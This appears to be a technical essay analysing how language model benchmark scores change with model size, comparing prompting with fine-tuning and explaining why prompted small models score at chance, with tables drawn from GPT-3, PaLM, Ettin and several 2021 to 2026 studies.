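On BoolQ, accuracy rises 6.1 points between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, or 1.8 per doubling, and 7.3 points between 13 and 175 billion, or 1.9 per doubling. dxu was right that the last model is much better, but the unusually wide gap in size before it is enough to explain why the improvement looks like a jump. The plateau before that gap is harder to explain away, since three models in a row score within 0.3 points of each other on a large test set. With no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, it's impossible to tell whether accuracy rose steadily or all at once.

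RTE is different because accuracy stays flat across the smaller models before it rises. The six smallest models average 50.7%, and none differs from 50% by more than chance could plausibly produce among six models. The next larger model is 3.6 standard errors above chance. This is a real size threshold for this set of models and prompts, though dxu placed it too early, at 2.7 billion parameters. That model's 56.3% was probably luck, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model scores 49.5%.

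How accuracy changes with model size also depends on the number of examples in the prompt. On RTE, one-shot accuracy rises only from 54.9% to 56.3% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then jumps to 70.4% with the largest model. Zero-shot accuracy reaches 62.8% at 13 billion parameters and then hardly changes. The largest model's improvement on round 3 of ANLI barely appears in its zero-shot and one-shot scores, which are 34.5% and 35.1%.

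On BoolQ, zero-shot accuracy falls from 66.2% at 13 billion parameters to 60.5% at 175 billion. The drop is nearly five times its standard error, and the larger model scores lower than it would by always answering yes. With one worked example, the same model scores 76.7%. It can evidently answer many of these questions, so its low zero-shot score must be partly due to how it responds to the prompt.

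The largest jumps in the experiment are on tasks other than classification. In two-digit addition, few-shot accuracy rises from 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. Sampling error can't explain these gains, but exact-match scoring can make progress look more sudden because it gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

Some of the curves in the "flat" group weren't flat either. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 82.3%, above the best fine-tuned score that Brown and colleagues listed (77.1%), so there was no gap left to close. On OpenBookQA, it scored 65.4%, up from 60.8% at 13 billion parameters, a gain of 1.2 points per doubling compared with 3.6 at smaller sizes. At the later rate, it would take about 18 more doublings to match the best fine-tuned model's 87.2%, so nostalgebraist had good reason to be pessimistic about this task if the trend continued.

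Sampling error covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. Two models of the same size can also differ because of randomness in training, and Brown and colleagues trained only one model of each size.

### The same pattern in newer, smaller models

The Ettin decoders, which are much smaller, also improve smoothly on average but unevenly on one task. Weller and colleagues tested them zero-shot on ten tasks, and the average score rose from 36.4 at 17 million parameters to 59.0 at 1 billion, or 3.8 points per doubling.

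One of the ten is Winogrande, where the model decides which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, so chance is 50%. The GPT-3 models also took this test, and their zero-shot scores make a useful comparison:

| Ettin decoder | Winogrande | GPT-3 model | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 50.9 | 125M | 52.0 |
| 32M | 53.1 | 350M | 52.1 |
| 68M | 50.1 | 760M | 57.4 |
| 150M | 53.7 | 1.3B | 58.7 |
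| 400M | 57.6 | 2.7B | 62.3 |
| 1B | 62.7 | 6.7B | 64.5 |
| | | 13B | 67.9 |
| | | 175B | 70.2 |

Winogrande's development set has 1,267 questions, so the standard error near chance is 1.4 percentage points. The three smallest Ettin decoders show no consistent sign that they can do the task. The 150-million-parameter decoder is probably a little above chance, and the 400-million-parameter one certainly is. Accuracy improves steadily from there. In both sets of models, accuracy is flat over a range of sizes and then rises without a sudden jump.

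The rise also starts at a smaller size in the newer models. Ettin's 400-million-parameter decoder matches the GPT-3 model with 760 million parameters, and its 1-billion-parameter decoder matches the one with 2.7 billion. The size threshold for a task can therefore differ between models, even when the method is the same.

More training explains part of the difference. Ettin's 400-million-parameter decoder was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as the GPT-3 models. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that measure the decoder needed about 3.5 times as much as the GPT-3 model it matches. The 1-billion-parameter decoder, which was trained on fewer tokens than the smaller one, needed slightly less than the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

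The content of the data may have mattered too. Weller and colleagues' pretraining data included written instructions with answers, which made up 1% of the text in the main phase and 5.4% in the last. Such collections often contain examples from the training sets of standard benchmarks, so these decoders had probably seen many questions in a similar format, while the GPT-3 models mostly had not.

### Why averages are easier to predict

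An average can rise smoothly even when individual tasks improve unevenly. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, GPT-3's few-shot score rose by 11.1 points on RTE and 7.7 on WSC, but only 0.2 on BoolQ. From 13 to 175 billion, BoolQ rose by 7.3 points while WSC didn't change. The SuperGLUE average rose both times because different tasks contributed to each increase.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, is a common way to describe one task:

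score = *c* + (*m* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *c* is chance level, *m* is the highest achievable score and *x* measures the model's scale, for example in doublings. The curve is steepest at *x*₀, where the score is halfway between *c* and *m*, and *k* sets how steep it is. With invented values of 50 for *c*, 100 for *m* and 1 for *k*, a model scores 50.9% at four doublings below *x*₀, 56.0% at two doublings below and 75% at *x*₀.

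On a test the size of RTE, the difference between 50.9% and 50% is too small to detect. Accuracy that is improving along a smooth curve can therefore look flat across several model sizes and then appear to rise suddenly. This is a problem for both sides of the 2020 dispute, because flat scores don't show whether a task will never improve or is about to, and a sudden rise doesn't have to mean that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

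Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, tried to get round this problem in late 2020 by using the pretraining loss, which was known to fall predictably as models grew. He rescaled GPT-3's benchmark scores so that chance was 0 and the best achievable score was 1, plotted them against the loss, and extended the trends to the losses expected of larger models. He concluded that close-to-optimal scores on these benchmarks would probably take at least a thousand times GPT-3's training computation. The method works best for groups of tasks, since a task still at chance has no trend to extend.

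David Owen of the research group Epoch AI later measured the error of such forecasts. He fitted S-curves to the scores of eleven families of language models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and used them to predict the results of models trained with ten times as much computation. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. An 18-point error is better than guessing would give, but larger than most of the jumps that nostalgebraist and dxu were arguing about.

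### How the 2020 predictions turned out

The first good test of the predictions was PaLM, a decoder with 540 billion parameters that Google announced in 2022. Its pretraining used 780 billion tokens and about eight times as much computation as GPT-3's. These are one-shot scores, next to the best fine-tuned scores that Brown and colleagues listed in 2020:

| Task | GPT-3 13B | GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B | Best fine-tuned, 2020 |
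|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 69.0 | 76.7 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| CB | 55.4 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 96.9 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 70.4 | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| ANLI round 1 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 52.6 | 73.8 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 48.7 | 50.7 |
| ANLI round 3 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 48.3 |

ANLI is the strongest evidence against the idea that flat curves would stay flat. PaLM scores far above chance in all three rounds, and in round 3 it beat the best fine-tuned score of 2020. dxu had listed only round 3 as a phase change, and nothing in GPT-3's one-shot scores suggested that the other two rounds would improve as well. The more general argument, that a model at chance may just be too small, predicted these results better than dxu's reading of the individual plots.

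Accuracy on BoolQ kept improving and nearly matched that of fine-tuned models. This fits dxu's prediction, although the gain since the 13-billion-parameter model looks more like a steady increase than a single transition. Accuracy on CB and RTE also improved, but their test sets are too small to show whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down.

PaLM was still behind the best fine-tuned models of 2020 on six of the seven rows. nostalgebraist was therefore right that prompting would continue to perform worse than fine-tuning on most of these tasks for a while, though several gaps closed faster than one would have expected from the flat curves. PaLM also had more training data than GPT-3 and differed from it in other ways, so not all of the progress can be attributed to size.

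On WiC, PaLM closed about half of the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned score, but this may not have required a model larger than GPT-3. A reader later commented on nostalgebraist's post that Matt Brockman had also closed half of the gap, using GPT-3 with a different prompt.

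## What prompting costs in parameters and labelled examples

On most classification tasks, a small model fine-tuned on a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples matches or beats a prompted model dozens of times its size. Prompting works best when the class names are self-explanatory or the answer depends on general knowledge.

### One model family, both methods

The simplest comparison uses the same models for prompting and fine-tuning. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) tested three versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, on classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, where chance accuracy is 50%.

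| Model | Parameters | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 82M | 48.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt2 | 124M | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| gpt2-medium | 355M | 53.5 | 87.0 |

The test set contained 200 of the 1,000 sampled reviews, so the standard error near chance is 3.5 percentage points. None of the prompted scores differs reliably from 50%. The 5-point rise in the fine-tuned column is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that size helped. The gap of more than 33 points between the methods is far too large to be noise.

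Raja and Vats write that both methods used the same five labelled reviews, but a fine-tuned model could hardly reach 82% accuracy with five examples. The fine-tuned models probably trained on many of the other 800 reviews too. The prompts also seem too long for GPT-2, which can process only 1,024 tokens. An IMDb review runs to about 300 tokens, so five worked examples and a test review would need around 1,800. Some of the text must have been missing from the input, which may have contributed to the chance-level scores.

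### How many labels a small model needs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) measured how many labelled examples fine-tuning needs to outperform prompting. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, which have 110 to 125 million parameters. They prompted six other models, most with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the same eight tasks.

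The training sets started at one example per class and grew in steps to the full dataset. At each step the team repeated fine-tuning 100 times, with different random choices of examples and starting weights, and repeated most of the prompting runs 20 times. The score was macro-F1. For one class,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* count the texts correctly put in the class, wrongly put there and missed. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

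The break-even point is the number of labels at which the fine-tuned model's average score passes the prompted model's. Pecher and colleagues also calculated a stricter version, which requires

mean(fine-tuned) − SD(fine-tuned) > mean(prompted) + SD(prompted)

SD is the standard deviation across repeated runs, so under this rule a fine-tuned model on a bad day still beats a prompted one on a good day. These are the break-even points for the best model of each kind, with the stricter figure after the slash:

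| Task | Classes | Labels to beat zero-shot | Labels to beat few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
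| SNIPS (voice commands) | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs about 100 labels on average to outperform prompting, but that average covers all the models, including prompted ones that are easy to beat. For the best models, the median in their table is 195 labels to beat zero-shot prompting and about 340 to beat few-shot prompting.

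Allowing for variation between runs raises the number of labels needed for fine-tuning to beat few-shot prompting by 100% to 200% on average. Most of the variation in few-shot scores comes from the random choice of worked examples. On SNIPS, 50 labels are enough to beat the average few-shot score, but even all 15,000 are not enough after allowing for variation between runs.

Tasks with many classes need the fewest labels in this comparison. News topics and voice commands have distinctive vocabulary, which an encoder can probably learn from a few examples. BoolQ requires relating a question to a passage, and BERT is less accurate on it than most of the other models, even with the full training set.

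The team also fine-tuned three of the prompted models, including two with 7 billion parameters, on the same labels. With ten labels, these models scored close to their results with the full dataset. BERT and RoBERTa needed 2,500 labels to match them on AG News and 20,000 on SST-2. Larger models therefore need fewer labels when fine-tuned, as well as when prompted.

The team developed the prompt wording on Mistral-7B and used it for all the prompted models. Better prompts for the others would probably raise the break-even points.

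### With full training sets

When labelled examples are plentiful, even much stronger prompted models have little or no advantage over fine-tuned ones on standard benchmarks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports macro-F1 for fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, and for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

| Task | Training examples | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted model |
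|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Prompting is more accurate on IMDb, fine-tuning is more accurate on the two topic tasks, and the two tie on SST-2. The SST-2 result may overstate the encoders' accuracy. The experiment's training, validation and test examples add up to exactly the size of SST-2's usual training set, which suggests that all three were drawn from it. That set consists largely of phrases cut from longer sentences, so a random split would put phrases from the same sentence into both training and testing.

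Worked examples didn't reliably help. On SST-2 they raised GPT-4o's score from 87.0 to 90.5, but on AG News they lowered Claude's from 91.4 to 90.6.

The difference in running costs is much larger than the difference in scores. At January 2026 prices, a million AG News predictions cost $6 to $10 with the encoders and $276 to $1,272 with the prompted models. These figures exclude the cost of labelling, which could outweigh the saving for anyone with only a few thousand texts to classify.

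### Which tasks favour which method

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned encoders do best on tasks with regular patterns in the wording. Besides the veiled hate speech described earlier, they tested versions in which emoji or similar-sounding characters replaced some of the words. The best encoder scored about 16 points higher than the prompted decoder on both. It also scored 16 points higher at finding legal text in source code and 4 points higher at detecting malicious code. The prompted model did better only at telling true statements from false ones, where a few thousand labelled examples can't cover the facts a larger model learned in pretraining.

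Some of the best results for prompting come from languages with fewer resources than English. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* ranks ten classifiers on 14 test sets in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-5 and GPT-4o have average ranks of 2.3 and 2.4, ahead of the fine-tuned encoders at 3.2. When classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most prompted models match or beat an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 hand-labelled sentences.

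The encoders beat most of the prompted models at identifying topics and genres, tasks that depend on a particular labelling scheme's definitions. The genre classifier needed only 1,772 labelled texts. The topic classifiers needed no hand-labelled training texts because language models had labelled their training data. For the parliamentary topics, a prompted GPT-4o labelled about 30,000 speeches. An encoder can therefore learn a task from a prompted model and then do it with far less compute.

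Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested the role of labelling schemes more widely. They took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer. With a zero-shot prompt, Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the original model had trained on the paper's labelled data.

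For 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, the problem was attributed mainly to a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. The label belongs to 150 of the test posts, and Jev gave it to 85. This explanation is only partly confirmed. Adding sentences that spell out the conventions raised scores by 2.5 points on average, while fully optimising the questions raised them by 14.4.

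Prompting also does worse than fine-tuning on other specialised labels. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a 2026 comparison of models for classifying conflict events, the best zero-shot model scored 65.9% and the weakest fine-tuned model scored 72.9%.

### Break-even points with newer models

Better prompted models raise the number of labels a fine-tuned model needs to overtake them, by much more on some tasks than on others. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compared Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong encoder, as the number of labels grew. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of 64 kinds of request to a voice assistant. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, DeBERTa never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full training set.

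This is the reverse of the pattern in the older models, where tasks with many classes needed the fewest labels. The number of classes explains part of the difference between hate speech and HWU64. The hate-speech task has three classes, so both break-even points are roughly 35 to 80 labels per class.

The CLINC150 result depends on the options the model is given. Iqbal and colleagues offered between 3 and 22 options for each text across their five datasets, always including the right one, and for CLINC150 they took the options from the same group as the right answer. Šuppa and Kopčan found that in a version with 76 options, Jev had a macro-F1 of 86.0, almost 10 points below the 95.7 of a published method.

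Both studies also fine-tuned larger decoders. In Iqbal and colleagues' study, a decoder with 4 billion parameters needed at most 2,500 labels to outperform Jev on each dataset, though its lead on CLINC150 was marginal. Šuppa and Kopčan gave each method 500 labels on tasks where Jev had fallen short of the published result. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59% of that gap, and a decoder with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. Using the labels to improve Jev's questions and adjust its probabilities closed 72%, so a few hundred labels can help as much when used to improve a prompt as when used to fine-tune a small model.

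Prompting compares more favourably with fine-tuning in emotion classification. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that the three best zero-shot systems performed, on average, almost as well as encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset. Fine-tuning did clearly better on GoEmotions, which had the most training data (24,802 texts).

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

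A fine-tuned model's size matters much more on a task that was not in its training data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen decoders, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict each participant's next choice in transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The score is the average loss, the same −ln *p* that fine-tuning minimises, so lower is better.

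Fine-tuning a model with 0.6 billion parameters reduced its loss on new participants in familiar experiments from 0.731 to 0.528. This raised the typical probability it assigned to a participant's actual choice from about 48% to 59%. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned model to 14 billion parameters reduced the loss only to 0.509, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. The loss reduction from fine-tuning was about ten times the further reduction from increasing the model's size.

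In the Qwen3 family, making a fine-tuned model ten times larger lowered the loss by 0.104 on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, compared with 0.014 on experiments that were.

People's choices are partly unpredictable, which limits any model's accuracy and may hide differences between model sizes. On tasks with more predictable labels, size can matter more after fine-tuning. For example, the largest Ettin encoder scored 12 points higher on MNLI than the smallest.

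### Does prompting need 100 times the parameters?

In a comment on the 2020 post about GPT-3, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-style model needs about 100 times as many parameters to compete with a BERT- or T5-style one. (T5 is a Google model that reads its input in both directions and generates text as its output.) Applied to prompting and fine-tuning, the estimate is a claim about the ratio

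*r* = *M* / *N*, where *A*(prompted, *M*) = *A*(fine-tuned, *N*, *n*)

*A* is accuracy, *M* and *N* are the two models' parameter counts, and *n* is the number of labels used for fine-tuning.

The estimate was reasonable for the models of 2020. Fine-tuned BERT-large averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE. Interpolating between the two largest GPT-3 models suggests that GPT-3 would need about 31 billion parameters to match that score with few-shot prompting, or 90 times as many as BERT-large. Those GPT-3 scores come from the development set. The largest model scored 1.4 points lower on the test set, and lowering the GPT-3 scores by that amount raises the ratio to about 160.

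nostalgebraist described the difference as the cost of choosing a GPT-style model, but reading direction explains little of it. When both kinds of Ettin model are fine-tuned on MNLI, interpolation suggests that a decoder needs about 1.5 to 5 times as many parameters as an encoder to reach the same accuracy. Most of a hundredfold difference must therefore come from prompting or from differences in pretraining. Large fine-tuned decoders can certainly classify well. In *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024), Llama3-70B beat RoBERTa-large, though it had about 200 times as many parameters.

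More recent comparisons don't agree on a ratio:

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Size ratio | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled hate speech | ERNIE, 118M | Qwen2.5, 7B | 60 | Fine-tuned, by 17 points |
| True and false statements | ELECTRA, 109M | LLaMA-3, 8B | 69 | Prompted, by 10 points |
| Familiar psychology experiments | SmolLM2, 135M | Qwen3, 14B | 104 | Fine-tuned |

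The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The last comes from Oh and Gobet, who used only decoder models. The smaller model in that row could process only part of the longest transcripts, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same choices.

The size ratio at which a prompted model matches a fine-tuned one also depends on the number of labels used for fine-tuning, so any reported ratio should include the label count. On AG News, RoBERTa fine-tuned on 100 labels is less accurate than the best few-shot model, but RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,000 labels is more accurate.

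The ratio of parameters in prompted models to those in fine-tuned models also changes with each generation. The 68-million-parameter Ettin encoder beats BERT-large on GLUE with a fifth of the parameters. If it did as well on SuperGLUE, the ratio for GPT-3 would rise from 90–160 to about 450–800. Prompted models have also improved, partly for reasons other than size. Pecher and colleagues found that on AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 labels to beat few-shot prompting of Flan-T5, but at most 100 to beat the best of the prompted models with 7 billion parameters or more. Flan-T5 has only about 250 million parameters, but it had trained on many tasks written as instructions. That training may have included AG News, which would give it an advantage unrelated to size.

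On some tasks there may be no ratio, because a larger model can't infer an arbitrary labelling rule that the prompt leaves out. For example, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" to label posts promoting hate groups, a rule that a model has to learn from labelled examples or a fuller definition.

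## Why prompted small models fall to chance

A prompted model can score at chance even when the probabilities it assigns to tokens contain good evidence about the right class. The score also depends on how those probabilities become an answer. This step can go wrong in several ways, and the score often gives a clue to which one it was:

| What goes wrong | Typical score |
|---|---|
| The output contains no permitted label | Near 0% |
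| The model gives almost every text the same label | Chance level |
| Synonyms take probability away from the right answer | Too low, sometimes below chance |
| The model picks a letter regardless of the answer next to it | Chance level |
| The model ignores the worked examples or follows them too closely | Anything from no gain to a fall to chance |

Large models have all of these problems too, though some are worse in small ones.

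### No permitted label

If a model writes its answer freely, a program has to match the text to one of the permitted labels. Anything that doesn't match counts as wrong, which probably explains GPT-3's zero-shot score of 0 on WiC. Some T5 models never produce a permitted label.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, saw scores near zero when they asked models to extract the day of departure from a request for a flight. An answer counted only if it matched exactly:

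| Model | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 1.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-3, 2.7B | 6.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3, 13B | 4.0 | 97.9 |

The largest of these models could evidently do the task, since one example raised its score from 4% to 98%. Its zero-shot answers were probably in the wrong format, for instance with extra words around the day.

The same thing may have happened in a newer study of news classification. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 AG News articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 rose from 0.525 without examples to 0.865 with one. A single example can hardly teach a model four topics, so it probably showed the model how to answer. Dwivedi and Soni also attribute the low score to badly formed answers, but don't report how many of this model's zero-shot answers were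 invalid.

The program that reads the answers can also lower a model's score. With five examples, Dwivedi and Soni's first program found no label in 76% of the answers from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so the model's F1 was 0.256. A second program failed on only 2% of the answers, and the F1 rose to 0.785.

It isn't clear what the first program did wrong. Dwivedi and Soni give the example of an answer that ends in "World" after a long explanation. But the first program, as printed, accepts any answer that contains a label, so it would have found "World" too. The two printed programs differ only in how they handle variant spellings of "Science/Technology", and only about a quarter of the articles belong to that class. The study also limited answers to 20 tokens, which would have cut off the example before the label.

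A tester can avoid invalid answers by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A model with no useful information about the correct label then scores at chance instead of near zero.

### The same label for almost every text

Even with this restriction, a model may favour one label whatever the text says. Zhao and colleagues found three sources of bias in GPT-3:

- It favours labels that appear often in the worked examples.
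- It favours labels that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model classified nearly 90% of reviews as negative.
- It favours words that are common in ordinary text. On a task with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The order of the examples in a prompt can determine whether a model seems able to do a task. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter model two worked examples, a negative film review followed by a positive one, and it classified 88.5% of reviews correctly. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

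The probabilities may still separate the classes well. With one biased prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews, but the probability was usually higher for positive reviews. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have produced an accuracy of 94%.

Finding the best cut-off this way requires labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias without them. It replaces the text in the prompt with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. It then divides each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the meaningless one:

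score(*y*) = *P*(*y* | text) / *P*(*y* | "N/A")

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2% when the input was "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative" (invented figures). The uncalibrated prediction is positive. Calibration divides each probability by its "N/A" value, so "Positive" scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94, "Negative" scores 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, and the prediction becomes negative. With two classes, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

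Zhao and colleagues tested this on six classification tasks. These are the average accuracies over five random sets of four worked examples:

| Task | Chance | 2.7B | 2.7B calibrated | 175B | 175B calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25 | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC (question types) | 17 | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
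| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 7 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| CB (entailment) | 33 | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Calibration adds an average of 14.6 points for the smaller model and 9.1 for the larger one, so bias affects both models but hurts the smaller one more. On SST-2, calibration closes about 60% of the gap between the two, which means much of that gap comes from bias rather than ability.

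RTE shows the clearest size threshold in the original GPT-3 results, and calibration doesn't remove it. With calibration, the smaller model still scores only a few points above 50%, so its outputs probably contain little usable information about entailment when it is prompted this way.

### How bias can turn gradual progress into a threshold

A fixed bias can make steady progress look sudden. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model predicts "positive" whenever its score for a text is above zero. The score has three parts:

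- The evidence *m* raises the score of positive texts by *m* and lowers the score of negative texts by *m*.
- The label bias *b* raises every text's score by the same amount.
- The noise varies from text to text, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the model's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ [Φ((*m* + *b*) / *s*) + Φ((*m* − *b*) / *s*)]

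where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The first term is the accuracy on positive texts and the second is the accuracy on negative texts. With *s* = 0.5, the results are:

| Evidence *m* | Accuracy with *b* = 2 | Accuracy with *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 58% | over 99% |
| 2 | 75% | over 99% |
| 2.5 | 92% | over 99% |
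| 3 | 99% | over 99% |

If each row were a larger model, the evidence would grow by the same amount with each size, but accuracy in the middle column would stay near chance for two sizes and then rise quickly. At *m* = 1, the biased model correctly classifies nearly every positive text but only 2% of the negative ones. Without the bias, the same evidence gives 98% accuracy.

The rise is steepest around *m* = *b*, where the evidence is just strong enough to cancel the bias, and it is sharper when there is less noise. With *s* = 2 instead of 0.5, the biased model's accuracy rises gradually, from 62% at *m* = 1 to 74% at *m* = 2 and 84% at *m* = 3. Bias therefore produces a clear threshold only when it is large compared with the noise. In real models the bias also changes with the prompt and the model, so an average over many prompts would usually rise more smoothly than the result for a single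 prompt.

### Probability split among synonyms

A model can rank the right answer below a wrong one because it gives most of the probability to other ways of saying the right answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model gives a lot of probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and little to the right answer, "whirlpool bath", which is a rare phrase, so "puddle" can rank higher.

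Their correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability after a short, neutral piece of text from the same kind of task:

score(*y*) = *P*(*y* | question) / *P*(*y* | "the answer is:")

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The correction is a close relative of contextual calibration, which also divides by the probability of the answer without the question. Holtzman and colleagues tested it zero-shot on GPT-3:

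| Parameters | OpenBookQA | Corrected | SST-2 | Corrected | BoolQ | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| 2.7B | 17.2 | 42.8 | 53.7 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 6.7B | 22.4 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 13B | 28.2 | 50.4 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| 175B | 33.2 | 58.0 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

On OpenBookQA, the uncorrected scores start below chance and pass it only at 13 billion parameters. The corrected scores are well above chance at every size, so this threshold came from the scoring. Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens, a more common method, helps less. It gives the smallest model 27.2%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

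The correction doesn't help on BoolQ, where only the largest model clearly beats always answering yes. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the questions need more reasoning than GPT-2 or GPT-3 can do without further training. But GPT-3 does much better on BoolQ with worked examples in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

It is less certain that synonyms cause most of the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with COPA, where a model chooses, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the questions so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each cause. The scored text was then the same for both options, so its synonyms couldn't favour either one. Across eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.7%, while the correction raised it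 to 74.8%. Most of the correction's benefit on COPA may therefore come from something else, although the reversed sentences are less natural, which could have lowered accuracy.

On SST-2, the correction also removes any general preference for "positive" or "negative", so the gain there doesn't show that synonyms were the cause.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when synonyms can't change the prediction. If all the other outputs together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, the leading option stays ahead even if all of that probability is added to the runner-up. In the invented film-review example from the first section, when the prompt included worked examples, "great" had a probability of 0.60 and "terrible" 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is smaller than the gap of 0.35, so synonyms couldn't reverse the result.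 In the zero-shot version, the probabilities were 0.04 and 0.01. The remaining 0.95 is much larger than the gap of 0.03, so synonyms could have reversed the result.

### Letters that aren't linked to answers

Many tests, including MMLU, avoid the problem of synonyms by requiring a letter as the answer. The model then has to link the right answer to its letter, which researchers call symbol binding. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt includes the fact that corn is yellow, and the model has to choose corn's colour from A (yellow), B (grey), C (blue) and D (pink).

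Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, measured how consistently a model chooses the same answer when the order of the options changes. Four answers can be matched to four letters in 24 ways, and the score for each question is the share of these orders in which the model chooses its most frequent answer. In an example from *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), a model chose the four answers 8, 11, 5 and 0 times, so its score was 11/24, or 46%.

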